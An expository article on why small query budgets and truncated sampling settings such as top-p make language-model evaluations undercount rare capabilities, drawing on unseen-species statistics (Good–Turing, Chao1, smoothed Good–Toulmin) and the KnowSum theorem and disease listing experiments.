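# Why limited sampling makes language-model evaluations miss capabilities the model has

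## How a language model draws its answers and what a test can see

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software running it ordinarily picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers. An evaluation grades a sample of these answers, and the number it draws, called its query budget, is often small.

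Undersampling means drawing too few answers to observe something the model would produce if asked more often. For example, a fact that appears in one answer out of a thousand will usually not appear in a sample of fifty, so a tester who reads those fifty may conclude that the model doesn't know it. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) treats undersampling as a neglected cause of misleading evaluations, separate from contamination (test questions that are in the model's training data) and overfitting to leaderboards. Those two problems raise scores, while undersampling lowers some kinds of score and doesn't affect others.

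### From probabilities to an answer

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token a raw score called a logit, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks a token and appends it, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If a theorem's name takes three tokens with probabilities 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9, it comes up in 0.9% of answers.

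*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the rule that picks the tokens the decoding policy. Sampling draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so for a given prompt one answer has probability 1, every other answer has probability 0, and repeating the prompt gives the same answer.

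Greedy decoding does not always produce the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that A has two equally likely endings while B has only one. Greedy decoding picks A and produces an answer with probability 0.3, although the answer beginning with B has probability 0.4. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) doubt that a single generated answer reliably shows what a model knows, partly because of step-by-step choices like this.

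Temperature is one of two further settings that change the probabilities before a token is drawn. It divides every logit by a constant. If one token is a hundred times as probable as another at temperature 1, it is about 720 times as probable at 0.7 and about 22 times as probable at 1.5. Lowering the temperature makes rare tokens rarer, but they remain possible at any temperature above zero.

Nucleus sampling, or top-p, makes a model's least likely tokens impossible to draw. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Working with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they found that decoding for the most probable text gave repetitive loops, while sampling from the full distribution gave incoherent passages. They blamed the incoherence on the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up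 too often. Their method keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and sets all the others to zero. Suppose six candidates have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, and top-p is 0.95. The first four add up to 0.97, so the method keeps them and the last two can't be drawn. An older method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens instead.

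An item can be missing from a sample because its probability is small or because the sampling settings have made its probability zero. More draws would find it only in the first case, but the tester can't tell from the item's absence which case applies.

### The chance of a miss

For a fixed prompt and fixed settings, p now stands for the per-draw probability, the chance that one answer shows the item. One answer misses it with probability 1 − p. If n answers are independent, each starting afresh from the same prompt, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n.

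| Per-draw probability | Miss rate, 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 3,000 draws | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | under 0.01% | about 0 | about 0 | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | about 0 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 29,956 |

When an answer's probability p is small, the chance of missing it in n draws is close to e^(−np), so the miss rate depends mainly on the product np. A tester who draws a thousand answers will still miss a one-in-a-thousand answer more than a third of the time.

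The last column comes from setting the miss rate equal to a tolerable risk α and solving for the number of samples, which gives n = ln α / ln(1 − p). Medical statisticians use the same formula to plan small trials. The cancer drug cisplatin can cause irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients, and Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, ask how many patients a trial of a protective therapy needs. If seven patients take the therapy and none loses hearing, the investigators can be 90% confident that the true rate of hearing loss with the therapy is below 31%.

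The same formula gives an upper bound on p when a tester has drawn n answers and seen no success. Solving (1 − p)^n = α for p gives a bound of 1 − α^(1/n). With α at 0.05, the bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three", for n above 30, to surgeons who report zero complications. After 100 draws without a success, the rule puts the 95% upper bound at 3%, and the exact figure is 2.95%. For very small budgets the exact formula is better. Five failures in five draws leave an upper bound of 45%, so a model that answers a question correctly nearly half the time can still fail it five times in a row.

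The bound is not a best guess. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) consider a new contrast agent for radiology that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the risk at 1.8%. But the old agent harmed only 0.15% of patients, and if the analyst starts by expecting the new one to be about as safe, the limit drops to 0.11%. Someone testing a language model may also have side information, such as how often a closely related model solves the same problem, which can move the estimate above or below 3/n.

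When a tester asks a model for theorems, Li and colleagues note, common ones dominate the answers and rare ones may not surface even after hundreds of queries. In an invented example, a model names one theorem per answer, with a 9% chance of naming each of ten common theorems and a 0.1% chance of naming each of a hundred rare ones. After a hundred answers, all ten common theorems have almost certainly appeared, since each has less than a one in ten thousand chance of being absent. Each rare theorem has only a 9.5% chance of appearing, so on average nine or ten of them do, and the tester sees about 20 of the 110 theorems.

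More draws reveal new theorems slowly, because nine answers in ten repeat the same ten names. A thousand draws show about 73 theorems, and three thousand show about 105. It takes roughly 7,600 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing every one. The small sample does hint at what is missing, because about nine of its theorems appear exactly once. Statistical estimators of unseen items start from the number of items seen only once.

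### When the settings rule an answer out

All of this assumes that p is above zero. Suppose that each of the 110 theorem names begins with a different token, and that the tester uses nucleus sampling with top-p at 0.9. The probabilities of the ten common theorems add up to exactly 0.9, so the sampler keeps only those ten and the probability of each rare one drops to zero. Even a million draws will show only ten theorems. With top-p at 0.95, the sampler also keeps fifty of the rare ones, and the count never passes 60. In both cases the tester sees the list stop growing and has good reason to think it is complete.

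Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Sampling*, measured how often real sampling settings make words unreachable. They chose 100 English words of medium rarity and found ten passages containing each one in books published before 1919. They gave open-weight models the 256 tokens before the word and checked whether the filter would keep every token of it. Under the settings that developers document or recommend (or the nearest temperature tested), between 22% and 57% of the words were unreachable in all ten of their passages. The filters let the word through in only 59 to 230 of the 1,000 passages.

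The worst result came from the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-4-E4B, which lost 57% of the words at top-p 0.95, top-k 64 and temperature 1. The version without that tuning lost 22% at the same settings, so the loss depends on how sharply training has concentrated the probabilities as well as on the filter.

The experiment shows that zeros are common under ordinary settings, but it doesn't measure how many facts are lost. The models all have fewer than 20 billion parameters, and a word that a novelist chose a century ago usually has acceptable substitutes, so losing it matters much less than losing the answer to a factual question. Whether a model can produce a word also depends heavily on the text before it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could produce 69% of the words in at least one passage, but it could produce the word in only 23% of the word-passage pairs. An answer that is impossible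 after one prompt may be possible after another, so a tester who varies the wording can recover some of what the filter removes.

Evaluators cannot always change the filter. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Moonshot AI fixes top-p at 0.95 for its kimi-k2.6 model and does not let users change the temperature. Support for these parameters also varies across OpenAI's models, particularly the newer reasoning models, according to its *Create chat completion* page. An outside evaluator who draws three thousand answers from a system like kimi-k2.6 and sees no success can correctly apply the rule of three, but the resulting bound holds for the truncated distribution. The model's probability for the answer before truncation could be higher.

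### Average scores and counts

Most benchmark scores are averages, and drawing fewer answers per question makes an average noisier without changing its expected value. If a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.3, a single draw scores 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. Its expected score is therefore 0.3, the same as the expected average of a thousand draws. The same is true of the mean score over a whole set of questions.

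Unlike the average score, a count of what the model can do at all tends to rise with the number of draws. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, each with a success probability of 0.3, and the tester counts the questions with at least one correct answer. One draw per question gives a count of about 30, and ten draws give about 97, while the expected average score is 30% in both cases. The true number of questions the model can solve is 100. The expected count is always lower, because a question with per-draw success probability p enters the count after n draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is less than 1 when p is less than 1. The theorem list is a count of this kind, and so is pass@k, the expected share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, when a tester reads it as a measure of everything the model can solve.

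In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) show the two measures diverging in real data. They looked for unsafe responses, which count as "successes" here. They ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench through the model Qwen 2.5 7B, with five answers per prompt in one run and 150 in another. The share of unsafe responses hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response about doubled, from 771 to 1,554. With Gemma 3n E4B, the share was 0.63% both times, while the number of prompts rose from 84 to 290.

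Some of that growth could be grading error. The automated grader agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 responses. A grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand would, over 150 draws, flag about 14% of prompts at least once even if every answer were safe. Such errors would barely change the average rate of flagged answers, but they would raise the share of prompts flagged at least once with every draw. The Gemma run makes this somewhat less of a concern, because only 5% of its prompts were ever flagged. Errors at that rate therefore cannot have been spread evenly over the prompts, though they may have clustered on borderline ones.

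### Three tests of having knowledge

To count the facts a model knows, researchers need a rule for deciding whether it knows each one. They use at least three rules, which can give different results for the same fact.

One rule is to check whether the model produces the fact at or above a chosen rate. That rate is hard to choose, and it has to be above zero by some margin because softmax gives every token a positive probability, so full sampling could eventually produce any text, true or false. To set a threshold for memorised text, Cooper and colleagues compare the probability of a passage from the training data with the probabilities of similar passages that the model never trained on, and treat only an excess over those as evidence of memorisation. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages from books, the thresholds lie between 10^−27 and 10^−21. Even at the upper end of that range, it would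 take about 3 × 10^21 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage. They therefore call a memorised passage extractable only if it is also nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of queries.

Gekhman and colleagues look at ranking instead. They collect plausible answers to a question, score each one using the model, and compute the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. If there is one right answer and it scores higher than three of four wrong ones, the model's knowledge of that question is 0.75, where 1 is perfect knowledge. The score can be the answer's probability or the output of a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. How often the model gives an answer doesn't determine its rank. A right answer with a probability of 0.1% ranks first if the remaining probability is spread over thousands of wrong answers that each have less.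 A right answer with 30% ranks below a common mistake with 50%.

The third rule tests whether a model can produce a fact in a familiar context. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give a model the text of a Wikipedia article up to the point just before the fact, then either let it continue or ask it a direct question. They count the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either task are correct. They count it as known only if more than half of the responses are correct on each of four questions asked without the article, with two phrasings in each direction. For example, a model might have to say both where Oasis played its first gig and which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. They draw eight responses per question at temperature 1, and they switch off step-by-step reasoning in the encoding test so that inferred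 facts are not counted as stored ones.

Each rule could give a different verdict on one of the hundred rare theorems. If the theorem appears in 0.1% of draws, a tester who takes 3,000 draws will probably find it, and one who takes 100 probably won't. Its name might rank above every invented theorem on a list of candidates. The model might also complete the name every time when given the opening of the article about it, but still fail one of four questions asked without the article.

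## The statistics of items not yet seen

Each of those rules starts from a fact the tester already has in mind. Counting everything a model could list is harder, because the tester must also account for items that have not yet appeared in any answer. Ecologists faced this problem with animals, and linguists with words, long before language models existed.

### Butterflies and Shakespeare's words

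In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned to England after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, *Estimating the number of unseen species*, 2015). Good and Toulmin improved on Fisher's answer in *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage* (1956). Their formula alternately adds and subtracts Corbet's counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on) and predicts 75 new species.

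In 1953, I. J. Good published a paper on a related question, the chance that the next animal caught belongs to a new species. The work went back to his codebreaking with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025). The obvious estimate of a species' frequency is its share of the sample. Gale and Sampson point out that this estimate is zero for every unseen species, even though a sample from a population with many rare species will probably miss quite a few of them.

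In an earlier paper, also called *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Efron and Thisted (1976) applied these ideas to Shakespeare to estimate how many words he knew but never used. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are distinct (counting "girl" and "girls" as two). He used 14,376 of these only once and 4,343 twice.

### The chance that the next draw is new

Suppose a tester draws 200 answers from a model, each naming one theorem, and gets 30 different theorems. Twelve of them appear once, six appear twice, three appear three times, and two appear four times. The other seven are common and make up the remaining 159 answers.

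An item that appears exactly once in the sample is a singleton, and the missing mass is the total probability of all items not yet seen. Let n be the number of draws, f₁ the number of singletons, f₂ the number of items seen twice, and so on. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is f₁/n. With 12 singletons in 200 draws, the estimate is 12/200, so there is about a 6% chance that the next answer names a theorem outside the thirty already seen.

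To see why this works, suppose we pick one of the 200 answers at random. Its theorem is absent from the other 199 only if it is a singleton, and 12 of the 200 answers are singletons, so the answer we picked has a 6% chance of being new relative to the rest. The 201st answer should have nearly the same chance of being new relative to the first 200.

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) gives the exact relation. An item with per-draw probability p contributes p(1 − p)^n to the expected missing mass after n draws and (n + 1)p(1 − p)^n to the expected number of singletons after n + 1 draws. The second contribution is n + 1 times the first for every p, so the method needs no assumption about how common or rare the items are.

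In the earlier example with 110 theorems, where the true probabilities are known, a hundred draws produce about nine singletons. This gives an estimate of 9%, which matches the average true missing mass. But any single estimate is noisy, with a standard error of roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n. For the 200-draw sample, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 1% and 11%.

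The University of Pennsylvania course notes *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* check the formula on transcribed conversations. The first 100,000 words contain 2,748 singletons, so the formula predicts about that many new words in the next 100,000. The actual number is 2,510. After 300,000 words, the formula predicts 1,427 new words in the next 100,000, and the actual number is 1,572.

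Over the whole corpus of more than 23 million words, the predictions are too low by an average of 14 new words per 100,000. If the distribution were constant, they should be slightly too high, because the chance of a new word falls over the next 100,000 words. A likely explanation is that later conversations cover new topics.

Newer estimators improve only modestly on Good–Turing. *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Boehme, 2025) searches for a formula suited to the particular sample, and the formulas it finds have a mean squared error roughly 80% of Good–Turing's.

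### A lower bound on the number of items

The missing mass is a probability, and many different counts are compatible with it. A missing mass of 6% could come from 12 unseen theorems with a probability of 0.5% each, or from 600 with a probability of 0.01% each. The number of items seen twice helps to narrow this down. A formula that goes back to the statistician Anne Chao's work in 1984, now called Chao1, gives a lower bound on the total. If S is the number of distinct items seen, the bound is

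S + f₁² / (2f₂).

For the sample of 200, this is 30 + 144/12 = 42, so the tester should expect at least 12 theorems that have not yet appeared.

The bound is easiest to understand when all the rare items are equally likely. Let λ = np be the average number of times a rare item appears in the sample. The chances that it appears zero times, once and twice are close to e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. The number of singletons is then λ times the number of unseen items, and 2f₂ is λ times the number of singletons. In the example, 2f₂ and f₁ are both 12, so λ is 1 and there are also 12 unseen items. Each unseen theorem has a 1/200 chance of being drawn each time, and together the twelve make up the 6% missing mass.

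If the rare items differ in probability, there are more unseen items than f₁²/(2f₂). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum of λe^(−λ) over all items is at most the sum of e^(−λ) times the sum of λ²e^(−λ). In expected counts, this means f₁² is at most the number of unseen items times 2f₂. The gap can be very large because extremely rare items add almost nothing to f₁ or f₂.

Because the bound holds for expected counts, an estimate from one sample can exceed the true total by chance. This matters a lot when counts are small. If only three theorems had appeared twice, rather than six, the formula would give 54 instead of 42, and if none had, it would require dividing by zero. Shakespeare's counts are large enough to avoid this problem, and the Chao1 estimate of his unused vocabulary is at least 23,800 words.

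### Predicting what more draws would show

A tester deciding whether to sample more answers wants to know how many new items they would bring. The extrapolation factor t is the number of further draws divided by the number already made. After 200 draws, t = 1 means another 200 and t = 3 means another 600.

An item counts as new if the first batch misses it and the second batch shows it, which happens with probability e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−λt)). Expanding the second factor as a power series gives

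e^(−λ) × [λt − (λt)²/2 + (λt)³/6 − …].

The first term is t times the chance that the item appears exactly once in the first batch. The second is t² times the chance that it appears exactly twice, with a minus sign, and so on. Adding up over all items and putting the observed counts in place of the expected ones gives the Good–Toulmin series:

U(t) = f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − f₄t⁴ + …

For the theorem sample, the first four terms at t = 1 are 12 − 6 + 3 − 2, so another 200 draws should produce about seven new theorems. The later terms come from the seven common theorems. At t = 1, a theorem seen 23 times would add one to the prediction and a theorem seen 24 times would subtract one, although neither count helps estimate what is still unseen.

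The full series predicts that a second body of Shakespeare's work as long as the first would contain 11,430 new words, with a standard error of 178. Efron and Thisted also fitted a model of Fisher's, which assumes a particular mathematical form for the spread of word frequencies and predicts 11,483. The two methods make quite different assumptions but nearly agree when predicting for a second body of work of this length.

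The series becomes unreliable when t exceeds 1. With four terms and t = 3, the theorem sample gives 36 − 54 + 81 − 162 = −99 new theorems, which is impossible. The powers of t multiply the chance variation in the counts, and they grow fastest in the terms that carry the least information about rare items. Good and Toulmin used a technique of Euler's to make such series converge. They thought it practical up to about t = 4, but they couldn't find a useful bound on the error.

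### Smoothing the series

Stopping the series early doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the stopping point. At t = 3, the theorem sample gives 36 after one term, −18 after two, 63 after three and −99 after four. The errors tend to alternate in sign, so averaging over several stopping points cancels much of the error. Efron and Thisted showed that Euler's technique amounts to such an average. Orlitsky and colleagues later extended the idea to other ways of choosing the stopping points and proved the first guarantees of its accuracy beyond t = 1.

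The stopping point L is a random number with a binomial distribution, the number of heads in k flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(1 + t). With k = 4 and t = 3, the chances of stopping after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 terms are 31.6%, 42.2%, 21.1%, 4.7% and 0.4%. Averaging 0, 36, −18, 63 and −99 with these weights gives about 14 new theorems. The general formula, called the smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator, multiplies each term of the series by the chance that the sum reaches it:

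U(t) = −Σ (−t)^i × P(L ≥ i) × f_i, for i from 1 to k.

Smoothing greatly reduces the weights of the later terms. When Efron and Thisted extrapolated to t = 10 using nine counts, the ninth count had a weight of a billion in the plain series and 0.424 after smoothing.

A larger k uses more information but also brings back more noise. For Shakespeare at t = 10, nine counts give an estimate of 45,188 new words with a standard error of 3,994, while nineteen give 53,867 with a standard error of 702,566. Orlitsky and colleagues derived a rule for choosing k from n and t, and found that a coin with heads probability 2/(t + 2) has a better guarantee. For the theorem sample at t = 3, their rule with this coin gives k = 4 and a prediction of about 13, close to the 14 above.

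### Why the smoothed estimate levels off

As t grows, the smoothed estimate for the theorem sample rises more and more slowly and approaches 22. The curve flattens because of the formula, though a tester could easily conclude that the model knows 52 theorems, the 30 seen and 22 more. When t is large, the chance that L reaches i is close to the binomial coefficient C(k, i) divided by t^i. The t^i in the series cancels this divisor, so the weights approach the binomial coefficients with alternating signs. For k = 4 they are 4, −6, 4 and −1, so the estimate approaches 48 − 36 + 12 − 2 = 22.

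Any sample would produce a plateau of this kind, including one from a model with an unlimited supply of theorems. Its height also depends on k, as the same counts level off at 12 with k = 1, at 18 with k = 2 and at 21 with k = 3. Efron and Thisted's variance formula, which sums each count times its squared weight, gives a standard error of 21 for the limit of 22.

The plateau disappears if we assume that rare items follow a power law, meaning that the number of items with probability above x grows like x^(−α) as x gets smaller. The predicted number of new items is then S × [(1 + t)^α − 1]. Eriksson (2026) discusses such distributions in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* and estimates α by f₁/S, the share of distinct items that are singletons. For the theorem sample, this gives α = 12/30 = 0.4.

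| t | Further draws | Series cut after four terms | Smoothed, k = 4 | Power law, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 400 | −8 | 12 | 17 |
| 3 | 600 | −99 | 14 | 22 |
| 10 | 2,000 | −17,480 | 19 | 48 |
| 100 | 20,000 | about −197 million | 22 | 160 |

The last two columns are fairly close at t = 1 but differ by a factor of seven at t = 100. The 200 draws cannot show which column is right, because the difference depends on theorems too rare to have affected the counts.

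Efron and Thisted ran into the same problem with far more data. They used linear programming to find the smallest and largest numbers of new words compatible with Shakespeare's counts, within about one standard error:

| t | Fewest new words | Most new words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 5 | 29,898 | 45,865 |
| 10 | 34,640 | 86,600 |
| 20 | 35,530 | 167,454 |
| No limit | 35,554 | No limit |

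The lower figure barely changes after t = 10, while the upper one keeps growing. Efron and Thisted concluded that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words he never used, and that no upper bound is possible. A good fit to the observed counts doesn't help much in setting one. Fisher's model fit them extremely well, but with the fitted parameters it predicts an unlimited number of new words, which no person could know.

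### How far ahead a sample can predict

Orlitsky and colleagues worked out how far ahead any method can predict if it has to work for every distribution. The limit on t is proportional to log n. If t grows more slowly than log n, the smoothed estimator's error as a share of the further draws shrinks towards zero. If t grows as fast as log n or faster, no estimator can achieve this for all distributions.

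The reach grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, so doubling the reach means squaring the number of draws. The natural logarithm of 200 is 5.3, and that of 600,000 is 13.3. Li and colleagues extrapolate to t = 100 from 600,000 listed theorems, well past the range that this result covers. Their estimate could still be accurate, since a particular distribution may be easier than the worst case, but that depends on the model's distribution.

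Even inside the range, the guarantee is weak for small samples. It limits the error only relative to the number of further draws, which is the largest possible number of new items. For n = 200 and t = 3, the basic bound allows a typical error of about 250 items, ignoring constant factors, while the prediction is only 14.

The estimator often performs much better than this in practice. Orlitsky and colleagues sampled words from *Hamlet*, which has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them distinct. With a fifth of the text (t = 4), the smoothed estimator already predicted the number of distinct words accurately. It also did well when they used the opening fifth of the play instead of randomly chosen words.

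Eriksson tested whether the estimator's error bars can be trusted. In simulations with about 1,000 draws, nominal 95% intervals around one smoothed estimate contained the true number of new *Hamlet* words 86% of the time at t = 2, but only 15% of the time at t = 5. For American surnames, the figures were 48% and 0%. These intervals account for random noise but not for the estimator's bias, which grows with t. Eriksson's own estimator uses weights that minimise a bound on the worst-case error, and its intervals contained the truth about 95% of the time in all four of these cases. At t = 5 with 5,000 equally likely items, they contained it 78% of the time.

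Hao and Li (2020) proved in *Optimal Prediction of the Number of Unseen Species with Multiplicity* that the limit falls to about (log n)/μ if an item counts as known only when it appears at least μ times in the new sample. So a tester who ignores theorems that come up only once or twice, perhaps because they might be lucky guesses, can't predict as far ahead.

### Independent draws and a floor on rarity

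All these estimates assume that the draws are independent and that the distribution stays the same. Animals often violate the first assumption because they move in herds or swarms. The second could fail for Shakespeare if his word use differed between kinds of writing, and Efron and Thisted warn that their predictions would fail if the newly discovered works were business letters.

Language models meet these assumptions more easily. If every answer starts afresh from the same prompt, with the same model and settings, the draws are independent and the distribution is fixed. The estimates then apply to the distribution the sampler uses. In the earlier example, where top-p at 0.9 cut off all hundred rare theorems, a sample of a hundred draws would almost certainly contain no singletons, so the estimated missing mass would be zero.

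A model that names twenty theorems in one answer usually avoids repeating itself, so the twenty are not independent. Eriksson solves this by treating the whole list as one draw and requiring only that different lists be independent. The Good–Toulmin series still works for t up to 1, but if each list has up to B items, the worst-case squared error grows with B². Nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to compute error bars for lists whose items depend strongly on one another.

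Estimating the total number of items also requires a lower limit on how rare an item can be. Suppose the model in the theorem example could also name a million obscure theorems, each with a probability of one in a billion. Their combined probability would be 0.1%, so 200 draws would have an 82% chance of including none of them. The sample would then look the same as if the model could not name them, but the correct total would be over a million.

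Orlitsky and colleagues note that methods for estimating the total number of items assume a known minimum probability for every item. Predictions for a fixed number of further draws don't need this assumption, because items rarer than any such minimum would hardly ever turn up in the new draws either. Eriksson phrases the two problems as "how much could one discover?" and "how much will we discover?"

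The first question has no useful answer for a language model without a cutoff, since full sampling gives every possible text a nonzero probability. A tester might count only theorems that have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in an answer. If each answer names one theorem, at most 10,000 theorems can meet this cutoff, and the total is at least well defined.

### Certifying a capability from a finite test

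Listing theorems is a narrow task, but claims about capabilities usually cover a whole family of tasks, such as all addition problems, and a test can include only some of them. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when a finite number of queries can support such a claim. Their results are much more encouraging for claims about average performance than for claims about every case.

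Suppose a tester wants to estimate a model's average error rate to within ε in each of m environments, each a distribution of questions. If the environments share no questions, the number of queries has to grow like m/ε². If they overlap, the tester can use one sample for all of them by drawing questions from a single mixed distribution and, for each environment, weighting every result by the question's probability in that environment divided by its probability in the mixture.

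The number of queries then grows like (1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε², where δ is the acceptable chance that some estimate is off by more than ε, and V, the χ²-radius, measures how far the environments are from the best shared mixture. For example, if each environment is a different half of one pool of questions, all the weights are 0 or 2 and V is at most 1. With m = 1,000 such environments and both ε and δ at 0.05, this expression is about 7,900, while m/ε² is 400,000. Both figures leave out constant factors.

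Claims about every case are different because failures can occur on questions that nobody asked. Wu and colleagues compare a flawless program with one that fails on a single block of consecutive inputs at an unknown position. If none of the tester's queries fall in that block, the two programs give identical results.

There are 2^40, or roughly 1.1 trillion, ways to pair two numbers below 2^20 (about a million) in an addition problem. A million queries have at most a 25% chance of hitting a block of 274,877 failures, so a perfect score on them can't reliably distinguish a flawless program from one with that many errors. By the rule of three, a million random problems without an error put the average failure rate below about three in a million, but that rate would still allow more than three million failures across all the problems.

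The argument also works with success and failure swapped. A program that fails a million addition problems could still solve a block of 274,877 others, and a tester would never discover this by drawing more answers to the same million problems. Wu and colleagues proved the result for Boolean circuits, including quite small ones, even when the number of queries exceeds the length of the circuit's full description. They expect something similar to hold for neural networks.

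A tester who knows more about how the program can go wrong may be able to do better. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s among chosen input bits is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the program is known to compute some parity function, ten random tests have a 99.9% chance of exposing a wrong one.

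## Experiments that ask a model to list what it knows

The main experiment of this kind is KnowSum, which Li and colleagues published in June 2025. They asked nine models to list theorems and diseases, then used the smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator to predict how many more each model would name if asked a hundred times as often. They add the seen and predicted items to estimate what the model knows. The lists are good evidence that small samples miss many items a model can name. The estimated totals are much weaker evidence because they are very noisy and may not measure knowledge at all.

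### The five steps of KnowSum

In the first step, the tester sends the same prompt many times. Li and colleagues report asking each model 30,000 times for the names of 20 theorems, with instructions to aim for variety and include rare ones. They asked 3,000 times for 50 diseases with their codes in the Disease Ontology, a standard catalogue. They used a temperature of 1 and turned nucleus sampling off.

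The second step removes invented items. A theorem passes if its name matches an entry in Wikipedia, MathSciNet (a database of mathematical publications) or ProofWiki (an online collection of proofs). The strict count includes only names that contain the word "theorem", while a looser count also includes lemmas, laws, conjectures and similar results. A disease passes if its name is at least 90% similar to a name or synonym in the Disease Ontology. The strict count for diseases includes only those of particular body parts, while the looser count includes any disease.

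The third step merges different names for the same item, identifying theorems by the address of the matching web page and diseases by their catalogue code. The fourth counts how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on. The fifth applies the estimator to those counts with an extrapolation factor of t = 100, which for theorems means predicting the result of three million more queries. Li and colleagues divide the number of items seen by the estimated total and call the result the seen knowledge ratio.

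The checking misses some errors. Mistral 7B's eight most frequent "theorems" include "List of Theorems" (given 574 times) and "Theorem" (279 times). For a name found through MathSciNet, the identifier is the search phrase, so two versions of one theorem's name can count as two theorems. These errors matter most when they create singletons, because at the settings used for most of the models, one false singleton adds almost nine theorems to the estimated total.

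### What the models listed

| Model | Released | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 2024 | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
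| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2024 | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

The theorem columns use the strict count, and the disease columns use the looser one. All nine models are now well behind the best available, and nobody seems to have published a similar count for 2026 models.

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total of known theorems. Li and colleagues find the estimated ranking more plausible because GPT-4o was trained on more text. But the same estimates put Mistral 7B and the 3-billion-parameter Llama ahead of GPT-4o, which is hard to explain by the amount of training text.

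A few famous items dominate the lists. GPT-4o named the Pythagorean theorem 29,848 times in 30,000 lists, and Gemini named it exactly 30,000 times. Eight names account for about half of Gemini's roughly 460,000 valid answers, which include only 122 different names even under the looser count.

The number of valid names also varies greatly between models. Mistral's most frequent theorem appears 868 times and makes up 5% of its valid names, so Mistral must have produced only about 17,000 valid names. DeepSeek-V3 produced about 570,000, but Mistral named five times as many different theorems.

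Claude's figures imply about 92,000 valid names. Three of its theorems appear exactly 4,994 times each, which suggests that only about 5,000 of its lists were counted. Claude may therefore have found few theorems partly because its sample was smaller, although Mistral found far more with even fewer valid names.

### How far the totals can be trusted

Li and colleagues tested the estimator by shuffling the responses, giving it a half, a third or a quarter of them, and comparing its prediction with the number of new theorems in the rest. Averaged over 100 shuffles, the predictions were close to the actual numbers for every model they tested.

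This is good evidence for predictions up to t = 3, the largest value tested. The published totals use t = 100, and nobody has checked predictions that far out. Li and colleagues chose 100 because the estimates stop growing around t = 80, but the formula levels off for any sample.

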